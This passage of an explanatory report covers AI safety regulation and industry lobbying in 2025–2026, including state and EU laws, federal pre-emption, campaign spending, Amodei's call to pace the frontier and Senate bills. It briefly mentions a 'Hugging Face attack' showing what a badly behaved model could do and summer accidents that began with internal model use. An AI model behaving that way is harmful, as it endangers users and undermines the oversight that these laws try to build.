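| Anthropic | SB 3444, Illinois | Companies should remain accountable | Opposed the liability shield |
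| xAI | Colorado AI Act | Musk has often called for AI regulation | Sued to block the law |

The Colorado law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so Musk could oppose it and still want limits on the most dangerous models without contradicting himself. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the law, Colorado replaced it with a version based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

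### Promises that became legal duties

Several practices that companies first adopted voluntarily are now legal duties for the largest developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a code of practice describes how developers can meet them.

| Voluntary promise | California | European Union |
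|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Developers must publish and follow one | Under the code, developers write one and send it to the regulator |
| Report on new models | Developers must publish a report at release | Developers must document models for the regulator and business customers |
| Tell governments about dangers | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers must report serious incidents |
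| Protect model weights | Developers must describe their security | Developers of the riskiest models must have adequate security |
| Use outside evaluators | Developers must disclose how far they use them | The code asks for them, with exceptions |
| Stop at a dangerous level | Only if the developer's own framework says so | No fixed level, but the regulator can restrict or withdraw a model |

Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the AI Act, whereas a company that refuses to sign a voluntary pledge has no duties under it.

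California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives outsiders a way to challenge a company over wording that used to be a private matter. Before 2026, such a challenge would have threatened only the company's reputation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

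The $1 million fine is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's definition of a large developer starts, and the leading companies earn far more. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to concern a company's board. It is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither law makes companies develop AI more slowly, and each company still largely chooses its own danger levels. But the laws do make it easier for companies to see what rivals have promised, and harder to abandon a promise quietly. This provides some of the visibility that a common rule for all companies would need.

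### Federal pre-emption and campaign money

Companies that operate in every state have an ordinary reason to want one national rule, since state rules can conflict. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of states that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

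A single national rule can be strict or mild, but pre-emption of state laws has mostly come with mild rules or none. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws without a national safety standard to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement in July 2026 that federal rules could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

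Schruers's association also fights individual state bills. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster use of AI. A company that publicly supports regulation can leave opposing specific bills to its trade association, so its own statements don't show all of its lobbying.

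Technology investors and executives also try to influence AI regulation through campaign spending. Leading the Future, a political action committee (a body that raises money to influence elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee wants a light national framework in place of varying state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed that law while its president was helping to fund a campaign against Bores. OpenAI is not responsible for Brockman's personal donations, but legislators elsewhere could easily conclude that sponsoring AI regulation may attract well-funded opposition.

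Meta set up its own committees, including one for California, and prepared to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an endorsement, because it cost money and made enemies in the administration's party. It also bought influence over the eventual rules, which any company would want.

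### A letter from the staff

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them.

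The signatories described the collective action problem almost exactly as it appears in the race models, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

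The request is modest but sensible, because without a way to verify what happens inside a data centre, governments could not enforce a limit on training even if they all agreed to one. John Schulman, one of the signatories, added that he would like laboratories to start designing verification mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved model could do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets out his three steps:

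1. Outside evaluators get access to each frontier company comparable to an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on shared safety standards and on limits to unchecked capability development.
3. Governments extend this coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so, but that step by itself would not slow any company down. The second would probably need legal protection, and Amodei asked for antitrust waivers. The third would require China's cooperation. The order is sensible because evaluators would give each company some reason to believe what its rivals said about the second step.

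The heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), although they endorsed rather different things.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. The next day he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. They can begin using evaluators and shared tests without either, but would probably need one or the other before agreeing to a joint limit on speed.

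Musk wrote only "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. He therefore had a commercial reason to be friendly, though an actual slowdown might reduce what Anthropic buys from him.

Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but left details to work out. Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that he linked it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", and insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the premise, implying that the industry had no need to slow down.

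Altman also told Fortune on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. The company may have given up very little by waiting, because its finance chief had already told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its own listing.

### Critics who see a moat

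David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to obtain rules that suited it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar complaint that safety rules shield established companies from competition. A slowdown would also tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, so those near the top have less to lose from it than those hoping to catch up.

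The details of the bills mostly count against this charge. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model has none of these duties, so the law would be a poor way for Anthropic, which endorsed it, to crush small rivals. The thresholds do cover a well-funded challenger, however, and rules that depend on a developer being able to withdraw a model are hard to follow for one that lets anyone download it. Nadella's worry about a handful of companies is therefore reasonable even if Sacks is wrong about Anthropic.

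Trump objected on 14 September by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Part of the answer is that an industry leader, such as Philip Morris, may expect regulation to protect its profits. The other part is the collective action problem. A company that would fall behind by slowing down alone has reason to ask for a binding rule, so the fact that it hasn't slowed down doesn't by itself show bad faith.

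One test of a company's calls for regulation is whether it resists any rule that would actually restrain it. OpenAI's record on this test is poor, at least until September 2026, because it opposed SB 1047 and sought relief from state laws. Anthropic's is better. It opposed the ten-year freeze and the Illinois liability shield, and spent money on candidates who favour safeguards. But the laws it has endorsed without reservation required little more than it already did, so it has not yet had to show that it would support a strict rule that was close to passing.

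### The Senate on the day of the accord

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch". Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that nobody knew how far the requirement would reach and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in prescription software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

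Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried with a broader bill on 29 September, while the companies' executives were at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
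- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

The 45-day wait would have been a small rule requiring every frontier developer to finish its model at least 45 days before selling it, so none would have lost ground to an American rival by waiting. The rule would not have slowed training, or internal use of the model, where the summer's accidents began.

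Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that America was in a race with China. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, so the result doesn't show how a vote would have gone. Cruz was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled, and he said the committee could not take it up before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

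Asked about legislation the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review, but did not commit to any bill. This is the forestalling effect that the experiments on voluntary programmes would lead us to expect. But Johnson had already said on 13 September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, so he may have used the accord more to justify his position than to form it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would voluntarily restrain themselves instead of maximising their value.

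### A test for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trump remains president, so any law needs his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

The dispute over state laws has already changed the leading House bill. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined twice-yearly audits of frontier laboratories with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also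 opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would license independent organisations to assess the companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power goes beyond anything in the accord. The act would also bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

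On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill's pre-emption so that it would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would help to distinguish companies that want a common rule from those that mainly want relief from California's and New York's laws. It would impose the same federal duties on every developer in the country but leave those states' laws in place. Schruers said on 1 December that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the objective, and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. His association had not been among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version, which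 restricted the states more.
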